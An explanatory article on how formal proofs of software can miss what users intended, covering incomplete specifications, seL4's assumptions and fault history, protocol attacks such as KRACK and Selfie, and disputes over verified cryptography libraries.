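# Gaps between formal specifications and intended properties in verified software

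## What a proof about a program says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. The *implementation* is the code that a machine runs. A *verified program* comes with a computer-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification under stated assumptions. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, the proof covers every input that the specification admits.

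The idea of proving theorems about programs goes back to a handful of papers from the 1960s. For a long time the method worked only on small programs. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) put the state of the art at a few hundred lines of code. Researchers have since proved theorems about much larger software, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert.

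Someone who receives such a program together with its proof still has to decide what to trust it for. The *intended property* is what that person wants from the program, and it may differ from the specification. Often nobody has written it down, and it may not be clear whose intention counts. Smith imagined a chain of orders that starts with a people who want peace. Their president decides that peace requires a strong defence, the defence department decides that a strong defence requires nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician is told to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Even a perfect proof about that program could have very little to do with peace.

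### The form of the theorem

A specification describes a result, and a program describes how to produce it. In Smith's example, the specification for a milk round calls for one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance. The program has to give the turns, street by street.

To prove anything about the program, its authors also need a mathematical account of what happens when the code runs. This is the *machine model*: a formal description of the programming language, the processor and the environment. Given a machine model, a program has a definite set of possible behaviours. For a simple routine, a behaviour is an input paired with the output it produces; for a server it is a whole sequence of messages in and out. The specification also picks out a set, namely the behaviours it allows. The theorem then has this form:

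> If the assumptions hold, every behaviour of the program in the machine model is a behaviour that the specification allows.

In symbols, with A for the assumptions, P for the program, M for the machine model and S for the specification:

> A ⇒ Behaviours(P, M) ⊆ Allowed(S)

The relation on the right is called *refinement*, and a program refines a specification when this relation holds between them. When the specification describes what the code should compute, the property is usually called *functional correctness*.

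The inclusion holds in only one direction. Where the specification allows several answers, the program may always give the same one, but it may never give one the specification doesn't allow. A specification that allows a great deal is therefore easy to meet, and every program refines a specification that allows everything. The theorem is also conditional. If one of its assumptions is false of the actual machine, the theorem is still true, but nothing follows from it about that machine.

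People write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program that helps construct a proof and then checks it. The *proof kernel* (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) is the part that accepts or rejects the proof. Designers keep it small so that other people can inspect it. The rest of the assistant can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks the result.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be right for the theorem's conclusion to hold for the running system. It includes the specification as well as the proof kernel, the other tools, the hardware and any unverified code around the program.

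### A sorting routine

Suppose a programmer has to write a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it like this:

> For every position i before the last, output[i] ≤ output[i+1].

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order. A routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification for every input, because an empty list has no positions at which the condition could fail. A proof kernel would correctly accept this proof, but anyone who used the routine would lose their data.

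Published work has contained this omission. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a paper by Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz on mistakes in the program-proving literature. Several of the publications they examined specified only that a sorting program's output be in order. Gerhart and Yelowitz credited Ralph London and C. A. R. Hoare, two early researchers in program proving, with pointing out that a loop that writes zero into every slot of the array would then count as a sorting program. Leaving out the requirement that the elements be preserved can be reasonable, for example when a routine only swaps elements and the code makes it obvious that none are lost. They asked only that authors say so, since otherwise a reader can mistake a proof of order for a proof of sorting.

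The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input:

> Every value occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

The empty list now fails for any nonempty input. Proofs about sorting commonly rely on three facts: a list is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. These facts are not enough to define "permutation", because, as Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed, they also hold for the relation "has the same sum". Under that reading, a routine could take 5, 0, 1 and return 2, 2, 2, which is in order and adds up to 6.

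When stated properly, the two clauses allow exactly one output for any given list of whole numbers, but the specification still leaves out quite a lot.

- **Running time.** A routine may try every arrangement of the list until it hits one that is in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, so a machine that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. Some proofs establish only *partial correctness*, meaning that the answer is right if the routine ever gives one, and a routine that loops for ever satisfies that.
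- **Memory use.** The routine may use as much working space as it likes, unless the machine model includes a limit.
- **What stays in memory afterwards.** The routine may leave a copy of the list in its working space, which matters if the numbers are salaries.

Specifications for problems other than sorting have had similar gaps. One in Gerhart and Yelowitz's collection, which had been used to demonstrate a mechanical verifier, was for a program that tests whether a number A is prime and reports the result in a variable J. It had one clause for when J is 0 and another for when J is 1, so a program that sets J to 2 satisfies both. The typical specification for a routine that looks up a key in a table did not require the table to stay unchanged, so a program could write the key into the first slot and report that it had found it there.

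Gerhart had made the mistake herself. She had proved correct a program that generates magic squares, grids in which the rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum, but had forgotten to require that the grid contain the numbers from 1 to N². A grid of zeros meets the remaining requirements. She and Yelowitz repeated a story about a student who handed in such a grid, infuriating a professor whose exercise had the same omission. Gerhart explained that she had become absorbed in the difficult number theory the proof needed. Her explanation is believable, but slightly worrying because it suggests that a hard proof can draw attention away from the statement it is supposed to prove.

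### Naur's text formatter

The best-known early case of a faulty program with a proof is a few lines of code that the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published in 1969. The program takes words separated by blanks or new-line characters and rearranges them into lines. Naur included a proof that it met its requirements, which were to break a line only where the input had a blank or a new line, to fill each line as far as possible, and to keep every line within a fixed number of characters.

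John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart used the program in a 1975 paper on testing, to show that a proof had not kept errors out. They found seven, ranging from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a paper of the same name that Bertrand Meyer published in 1985. Gerhart and Yelowitz described the main kinds:

- The program had no explicit provision for stopping.
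- If it did stop, the last word stayed in its buffer, the temporary store for the current word, unless a blank or a new line came after it.
- Under some conditions the output began with extra line breaks and blanks.
- The program mixed up two symbols for the new-line character.

They also found a weak point in Naur's argument for the program. He asserted that the character before the first one in the buffer was a blank or a new line. At the start of the text, this is true only if the text begins with a blank or a new line, and the requirements did not include that condition.

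The requirements were also incomplete. They did not specify whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, or how the text ends, so for some inputs nobody could tell whether the program was wrong.

A second proof also missed an error. London corrected one error and proved that the corrected program never accessed anything outside its array, that the buffer held only legitimate parts of words, and that the words it output were output properly. He did not prove that every word reached the output, and the last word could still get stuck. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought an ordinary test might well have revealed this.

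Both proofs were done on paper, and machine checking would have solved only part of the problem. A proof kernel would have rejected Naur's assertion about the first character, because it does not follow from the requirements. But it would not have detected that London's list of things to prove omitted the requirement that every word appear.

Goodenough and Gerhart also wrote a better specification in careful English. The University of Washington's *CSE503* course notes point out that it had already gone through several revisions, but Meyer still found six of his seven "sins" of specification in it. It described the input first as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words. It also required correct output up to the point of an error, but left unclear whether that point was the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer's remedy was to write the specification in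 mathematics first and derive a short English description from it. This deals with ambiguity but cannot guarantee completeness. The sorting and magic-square specifications were formal or nearly formal, and each still lacked a necessary clause.

### The program, the model and the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof would not have helped, because it would have relied on the designers' model of what can appear in the sky, which did not include the moon.

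Smith distinguished the relation between a program and a model, which the mathematics of verification deals with, from the relation between the model and the world, for which he held that there was no theory. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness".

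He gave an example of how a program can meet its specification without doing what the programmer intended. The program must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1, and it returns −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 fixes the problem. His other example, a contract for a refrigerator, is harder to specify completely. The buyer asks for an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, power use of at most 200 watts, and a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer also relies on hundreds of things that the contract leaves out, such as the refrigerator not flinging projectiles when somebody opens the door. The contract would also have to describe proper use, because if a customer puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature, the fault lies in the use.

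Nancy Leveson, who works on the safety of software-controlled systems, made the same point about accidents in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, verification leaves out the relation that matters most for safety.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it by deduction. A program, in his view, is a causal model of such a structure. It makes a physical machine do things, and deduction cannot establish what a physical machine will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable and generally applicable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

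Computer scientists were furious. One letter to the journal, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that Fetzer had misunderstood the aim of verification and that it was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later wrote, in an online argument, that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. These two positions are fairly close. In *Program and Code*, the computer scientist Reiner Hähnle suggested using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that produces signals in a computer, which removes much of the remaining disagreement.

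In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gave a cheeky refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a real program on real hardware. Any program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and proving this takes a single step of logic. This defeats the claim as stated, but such a specification rules nothing out. Fetzer was right on the narrower point that, for a specification that does rule something out, the argument needs a premise about the hardware that has to come from outside the proof.

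The proof may still have value. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also uses a model of the steel and the traffic, and the calculation cannot show that the steel in the bridge matches the model. Smith made the same complaint about simulation, which also runs inside a model, and he said that people reason from partial models just as computers do. In place of certainty, he proposed experience in actual use, with proof as added insurance. Hoare (1996), on the other side of the argument, reached a compatible view. He found that software had become reliable mostly through methods used in other branches of engineering, such as inspection, targeted tests, the removal of errors from products in use and deliberate over-engineering, while proof had played only a small direct part in large-scale programming.

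A proof adds to those methods by narrowing the search for faults. If the theorem holds and the system still does something its users did not want, the cause must lie in one of a few places.

### Where a gap can open

Suppose a payroll program contains a verified sorting routine. The first things to check are the proof's *assumptions*, because the theorem gives no support if they don't hold. The proof may assume, for example, that no other part of the program changes the list during the sort. The next thing to check is the *specification*, which may omit something the payroll office takes for granted, such as the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input. Even a correct specification leaves some *behaviour unspecified*, so the routine may satisfy it and still leave a copy of everyone's salary in memory.

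The *unverified code* around the routine can also cause errors. If the code that reads the records from disk drops the last one, the routine will correctly sort an incomplete list. The program can also leak secrets through *side channels*, which are effects other than its output, such as timing and power use. With some sorting methods, an observer can learn something about how far out of order the salaries were from the time taken. Finally, the *proof tools* could have a soundness bug, a fault that lets a tool accept a false statement, so the routine might not meet its specification even though the proof was accepted.

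## Reading the theorem and listing what it assumes

A reader has to work out what a theorem claims before listing what its proof assumes, and this can take longer than most buyers of verified software will spend. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand the main theorem about the seL4 kernel well enough to prepare two graduate lectures on it.

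seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the processor. It gives programs memory and processor time, carries messages between them and keeps them apart. Heiser (2026) puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its developers publish their theorems, their assumptions and the faults that turn up, so an outsider can compare the three.

### What the theorems cover

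*seL4 Proofs*, an overview by the seL4 Foundation, describes each theorem about the seL4 kernel in ordinary language. The central theorem is functional correctness of the kernel's C code. If its assumptions hold, it rules out whole classes of programming error. The Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, memory leaks and null-pointer dereferences (attempts to use a pointer that points at nothing), among others. An early paper on the proof, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. For some configurations, a further proof now connects the C code to the machine code, which removes that assumption.

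The integrity theorem states that a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation. seL4 grants authorisation through *capabilities*, tokens that each permit certain operations on a certain object. The theorem doesn't guarantee that engineers assign capabilities sensibly. If an engineer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, either can corrupt the other without violating the theorem. The Foundation offers a tool that sets up capabilities from a written description, but the proof that it does so correctly covers only some configurations.

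Confidentiality means that a program cannot obtain another program's information without authorisation. The confidentiality theorem guarantees this only between *domains*, groups of programs that the kernel runs on a schedule, rather than between any two programs on the machine. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof also assumes device interrupts are off, which is easy to miss. Drivers must then check their devices repeatedly for events, and many systems can't work that way. As of 2018, nobody had proved a weaker theorem that still protects memory with interrupts on, though one might expect such a theorem to hold.

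seL4 has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every theorem has been proved for every processor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft had also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for the version of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor. The Arm proof for that version was still in progress. seL4 kernels that run on several processor cores at once or use Intel's virtualisation extensions are unverified. A product can therefore use seL4 in a configuration that has not been verified.

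### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* first lists the kernel code that is not verified. The kernel contains about 340 lines of Arm assembly, and a similar amount on other processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing hardware directly. The proof assumes these lines are correct. It also assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state, so it does not cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. The assembly and boot code total roughly 1,500 lines, compared with about 10,000 lines of verified C.

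Some of the assembly manages the processor's caches, which hold fast copies of memory, and its store of recent address translations. The proof assumes that this management is correct and doesn't affect what the kernel does. It also assumes that the hardware works as modeled, stays within its operating conditions, and is not tampered with.

*Direct memory access* lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that no such device is present or that none misbehaves, because a misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel. An ordinary driver can run as an unprivileged program and cannot break the kernel's security, but a driver for a device with direct memory access needs its own proof before seL4's theorems apply to the whole system. On some processors, even writing to a read-only hardware register could halt the machine, so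 a driver with access to such registers also needs a proof, or a verified component that checks its writes.

The virtual-memory assumption is harder to see. Virtual memory translates the addresses that programs use into places in physical memory, and the kernel uses it to keep programs apart. The developers have fully verified this use. But the kernel's own memory accesses go through the same translation, and the machine model assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The developers justify this assumption by proving a list of conditions about the kernel, but they have no machine-checked proof that the list is complete. The Foundation acknowledges that "you have to trust us" on this point.

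The last item applies only to confidentiality. The proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass, but the Foundation says this is false because the model omits timing. The Foundation also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly, but it considers these two assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than the others.

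Even a careful list of assumptions can miss something. When Murray and his colleagues finished the confidentiality proof in November 2012, they warned that someone might move seL4 to a new processor with an extra register and forget to clear it when switching between programs. The proof could still go through, because the kernel never reads that register and the model doesn't include it. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind on a processor the proof already covered. ARMv6 has a small piece of state that tracks exclusive access to memory, and seL4 did not clear it on a switch, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The team then began proving theorems over a detailed model of Arm's instruction set to look for other state they had missed.

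Instruction-set models can also differ from the hardware they describe. Murray and van Oorschot examined a model of about 7,000 lines, which another group had used to prove isolation properties for Arm. Arm's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning they can change from moment to moment, but in the model they have one fixed value. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown result, which is not guaranteed on any Arm chip. Murray and van Oorschot judged that this was unlikely to affect the isolation theorems, so whether a model is accurate enough depends on the theorem it is used to prove.

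The hardware can also depart from any reasonable model. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which change memory cells without writing to them. In April 2018 the seL4 developers added defences against Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on the way modern processors execute instructions (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release*, 2018).

The Foundation argues that these assumptions are no weakness, because an auditor can study a few small pieces of code instead of many thousands of lines. That is right for an auditor who reads the list. Murray and van Oorschot compare it to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although a page explaining why the proofs make no such promise came second in a search for "seL4 proofs". June Andronick, who has worked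 on the proofs, was worried enough to warn the seL4 community about it. Inappropriate claims "could have serious consequences in real systems", according to Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*

### What has gone wrong

For each security fix, seL4's release notes give the affected configurations, what an attacker would need and how bad the damage could be. The table covers the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists no security fixes.

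| Release | Fault | Did it reach a verified configuration? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Null-pointer dereference when passing an interrupt to a virtual processor | No: multicore Arm with virtualisation | Crash |
| 13.0.0 | Cache operation on a page without write access | No: 64-bit Arm without virtualisation | Crash |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written back to main memory | Unclear: some Arm platforms | Old memory contents stay readable |
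| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Wrong bookkeeping for virtual processors | No: Intel with virtualisation | Crash |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Cache operation on a page that is no longer mapped | Yes: 32-bit Arm without virtualisation | Crash |
| 16.0.0 | Jump to an address of the attacker's choice when a virtual machine fails to start | No: 64-bit Intel with virtualisation | Attacker's code runs inside the kernel |
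| 16.0.0 | Register PAR_EL1 mishandled when switching between programs | Yes: Arm with virtualisation | One program can overwrite another's value in that register |

The worst fault, which let an attacker run code with full kernel privileges, was in an unverified configuration. The null-pointer dereference was also in an unverified configuration, and functional correctness rules out such errors wherever the proof applies. The two faults that definitely affected verified configurations both involved published assumptions, one about cache management and the other about register switching.

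Both faults resembled earlier ones, which is a reason to recheck any assumption that has already failed once. The 2024 notes described a crash from a cache operation on 64-bit Arm and listed 32-bit Arm as unaffected. Two years later a similar fault turned up on 32-bit Arm, where it had been present in every earlier version. The register fault resembles the one Lyons found in 2012, since in both cases the kernel mishandled a piece of processor state during a switch.

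The damage a fault can do also depends on which capabilities each program holds. To trigger the 2026 cache crash, a program must be able to map and unmap memory pages. The standard frameworks for building seL4 systems, Microkit and CAmkES, don't give their components that ability, but a system that lets a component create its own kernel objects may well do so.

The Foundation claims that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. The July 2026 fixes came after that claim but don't contradict it, because both faults were in code or hardware behaviour that the proof assumes to be correct. The Foundation also described the defects in the unverified parts of verified configurations as "small", which is harder to defend now that its own notes rate the 2026 cache crash as critical.

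This record comes from the kernel's developers, who have an interest in making it look good, but other people have also examined the kernel. A developer at Neutrality, a company building on seL4, reported the 2025 crash. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported two potential problems in the handling of address translations. These reports concern parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, as one would expect if the proofs work.

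Later in 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced version 17.0.0, which fixed faults in unverified configurations. The release followed an audit of code that is part of verified configurations but not covered by the proofs. The foundation thanked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for reporting a number of the issues. The announcement does not mention whether an AI system found them, or which of them affected a verified configuration.

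New proofs have also revealed faults. Work on the mixed-criticality proofs uncovered several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0. Two people proving integrity for 64-bit Arm independently found that the kernel could undo a write to a virtual processor's timer register.

### An attack with full knowledge of the system

The best evidence for seL4 from outside its own project comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA hired professional attackers, a Red Team, to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots.

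At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with each vehicle's documentation and source code, and it found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first phase, the researchers replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team again had the source code and six weeks, but this time it did not get in. The quadcopter ran a different operating system, eChronos, so this did not yet test seL4.

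In the second phase, seL4 ran on the computer that handled communication and flight plans. One partition held the security-critical code. The other held Linux and an unverified camera application, to imitate a real product whose old software can't all be replaced. The Red Team could try to break in from outside, and it also had administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken into it. It still couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and wrecked the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

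For the third phase, the researchers added a monitor that keeps a vehicle inside a set area. In a demonstration, neither malware from a dishonest maintenance worker nor malware in a new camera module could make the helicopter leave its zone.

The result is impressive, and the comparison with the first six weeks is its most useful part, because the attackers had the same kind of access before and after. But the rules excluded physical attacks, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. Two of the paper's three authors worked at DARPA. A failed attack also can't show that the system had no vulnerabilities. The two faults that reached verified Arm configurations in 2026 had been in every earlier 32-bit version of the kernel.

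### Networks and attackers

A proof about a network protocol needs assumptions about an attacker who can delay, drop, repeat or redirect messages, and a model of how the honest machines handle those messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi at the time. Other researchers had already proved WPA2's central handshake secure.

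In the handshake, a phone and an access point that share a secret agree on a fresh session key:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone picks its own random number, computes the session key from the shared secret and both numbers, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same key and confirms this to the phone.
4. The phone acknowledges the confirmation and *installs* the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.

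For each packet, the phone combines the session key with a counter to produce a stream of bits, which it then combines with the data. It must never use the same key with the same counter value twice. Installing a key resets the counter to its starting value, which is harmless if the key is installed only once.

The trouble starts when an acknowledgement gets lost. The access point then repeats its third message, and many phones responded by installing the same key again. An attacker sitting between the two machines could cause this by holding back the acknowledgement. By the time the repeated message arrived, the phone had already sent some encrypted packets. It reinstalled the key, the counter went back, and the next packets reused the same streams. If *k* is a repeated stream and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the data in two packets, the attacker sees:

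> c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess the first packet can work out the second. Such a guess is often possible because much network traffic is predictable.

The attacker never learns the session key and doesn't impersonate anyone. The earlier proof had established that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and both remained true. The model did not represent when or how often a phone installs a key.

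Selfie is a simpler attack, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019. It targets TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Two machines can use TLS with a key they agreed on beforehand instead of certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key, and each sometimes starts a connection and sometimes answers one.

1. Alice sends Bob a request to connect.
2. The attacker intercepts it and sends it back to Alice.
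3. Alice's server software sees a request under the shared key, takes it to be from Bob, and answers with proof that it knows the key.
4. The attacker passes this answer to Alice's client software, which checks it and takes it to be from Bob.
5. The two halves of Alice's machine complete the connection with each other.

Alice now believes she has reached Bob. If she was sending him a backup of her files, it has gone to her own disk. The attacker can't read anything, but the protocol has failed to ensure that each side knows who the other is. The proofs assumed that no machine uses the same key in both roles. Someone deploying TLS could easily have met that condition had they known about it, for example by using a different key for each direction.

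Murray and van Oorschot describe a third way a proof can fail to cover the protocol in use. To prove the security of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to it so they could analyse its key exchange separately from its data traffic. Their proof therefore applies to the altered version. An outsider can't easily tell whether the added message stops a real attack or only makes the proof possible.

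### Assumptions about the calling program

A software library's surroundings are the programs that call it. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem described OSS-Verify, in which an AI agent writes machine-checked proofs about open-source libraries. Its specifications come from *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that developers already use to feed a library random data and see whether it crashes. The agent proves that no input under 64 megabytes crashes the harness. The proofs cover 239 harnesses across 123 libraries.

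Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should never copy more data than remains, but it mistakenly compares the request with the *total* length of the stream. The harness reads once, from the beginning, where the remaining length and the total length are the same, so the proof succeeds. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read covers bytes 41 to 80, and the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end.

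Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skips any that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this harness would cover every program that follows the rules. An AI agent works out the rules from the code and documentation, writes the harness and states the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences. People then review the result. Lim and colleagues built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs. On average, the original harnesses used 22.1 percent of a library's functions, and the new ones used 89.3 percent.

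That percentage counts functions, but the bug in their example depends on the order of calls, so the percentage measures only part of the improvement. The new harnesses are much harder to verify because the prover must handle call sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

The new kind of harness can also leave out permitted behavior. Lim and colleagues note that a program may have several streams open at once, but their example harness allows only one. It also limits each read to 63 bytes, although its buffer holds 64 and their written rule permits a full read. The original harness always requested 64 bytes. A proof using the new harness would therefore miss a fault that appears only on a full read, which the original would have caught.

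### Matching the proof to the deployed system

The first check is whether the proof is about the program that will run. For seL4, this means comparing the build settings, including the processor, number of cores, virtualisation and choice of scheduler, with the Foundation's list of verified configurations. Since version 14.0.0 every supported Arm platform has had a verified configuration, but the builder still has to select it. Until 16.0.0, one default for 32-bit Arm with virtualisation differed between ordinary builds and verification builds, so a developer who kept the default had a different kernel from the one in the proof. With the wrong compiler settings, the machine-code proof does not apply and the user has to trust the compiler.

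The mismatch can be larger for OSS-Verify. Its proofs cover a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Someone who uses the same library on an Intel server without those checks runs different machine code.

A hospital that wants to prevent two programs from learning each other's patient records needs the confidentiality theorem, which assumes that the programs are in separate domains and that interrupts are off. If the hospital can't turn interrupts off, it should record that the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover its system, even if other theorems do.

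What remains is the list of assumptions, and somebody has to answer for each one. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish conditions that the people running a system can control, facts about the hardware that they can only hope are true, and limits on what an attacker can do. The distinction helps in deciding whom to ask. For a system built on seL4, the answers might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it |
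|---|---|
| The deployed kernel matches a verified configuration | The engineer who builds it |
| Assembly, boot and cache code are correct | The kernel's maintainers, provided the operator installs their fixes |
| The processor behaves as the model predicts | The chip maker |
| Devices with direct memory access leave the kernel alone | The authors of their drivers |
| Capabilities keep the programs apart | The engineer who designs the system |
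| Attackers can do no more than the model allows | The person who decides which threats matter |

A verified library needs one more row, for the requirement that programs call it only in permitted ways. The developer of each calling program is responsible for meeting that requirement, and can do so only if the rules are written in a form people can read. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness for all of them would be too large to review properly.

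The answers also go out of date. An operator who installed seL4 15.0.0 in a verified 32-bit Arm configuration in spring 2026 had good reason to be satisfied with the answer in the row about cache code, but needed to upgrade by late July.

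## Testing the specification against what was wanted

Even when every assumption behind a proof holds, the specification may not describe what the program's users wanted.

Cryptography is a good field for seeing how specifications go wrong, because somebody has usually written down the intended property. A standards body publishes each algorithm in English and pseudocode, normally with *test vectors*, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. In the usual workflow, as Bhargavan (2025) describes it in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, researchers translate the standard into a formal specification and then prove that fast code computes the same function. People do the translation by hand, and the proof does not cover it.

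### The record of HACL*

HACL* is a verified cryptographic library from a collaboration between the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Firefox and Linux use code from it. Its source is 245,000 lines of F*, a language with a built-in verifier, which the project's tools turn into 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped build the library, describes errors found over its nine years of use. The team twice found errors in the high-level specifications. Both times it had to change the code and proofs too, so the verified code had presumably contained the same mistakes. Users more often found errors in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that go with the generated code, for example in the handling of byte order on machines the developers hadn't tested.

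Two errors in nine years is a very good record, but the count is the developers' own and includes only errors that somebody noticed. Bhargavan doesn't describe the errors, so an outsider can't judge how much harm they could have done. The specifications make up only part of those 245,000 lines, so the error rate per line of specification is higher than two per 245,000.

### The dispute over libcrux

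libcrux is a newer library, written in Rust by Bhargavan's company Cryspen. It reuses code from HACL* and adds two algorithms that should withstand quantum computers: ML-KEM, with which two machines agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. For the proofs, a tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*. Bhargavan's 2025 talk lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal as users of the ML-KEM code.

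In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two Arm machines. One of them lacked certain processor instructions, and the unverified code that replaced them computed wrong hashes. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software reported further errors, all in unverified code. The firm's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a message counter that went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so that the library would encrypt new messages with values it had already used, the same kind of reuse that KRACK exploited. Another error let a single malformed message crash the program, because somebody had commented out the code that handled it properly.

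Cryspen answered a week later with the post that contains the HACL* record. Bhargavan acknowledged two of the bugs, including the faulty replacement code, which he had written himself. He didn't mention the counter. He mainly argued that a proof covers only the modules it is about, and that the rest of a verified library needs the same review and testing as ordinary software. He described libcrux as a young library in pre-release, whose repository records what Cryspen has proved about each module, and he advised people to talk to the developers before relying on it. Cryspen had also started rewriting its documentation to make these limits clearer. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one.

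The critics responded with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reports two errors in the ML-KEM specification and a false statement in a proof. Nadim Kobeissi, who works at the firm, presented the full case in a preprint, *Verification Theatre* (2026), which counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specification or proof code. The last of those four is an incorrect specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which undermines some of the proofs that rely on it.

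The thirteen findings vary in seriousness. Kobeissi reports that one byte-order error caused real decryption failures in Signal. But in both ML-KEM specification errors the running code was correct, so an attacker would have gained nothing from them, and "vulnerability" is a strong word for them. Another flaw reduced the number of possible signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which Symbolic Software acknowledges is still far too many to search.

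Both companies sell services in this field, and their dispute became bitter. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the developers and give them time to investigate. Neither side is neutral, but the critics give file names and line numbers, so anyone can check their main claims.

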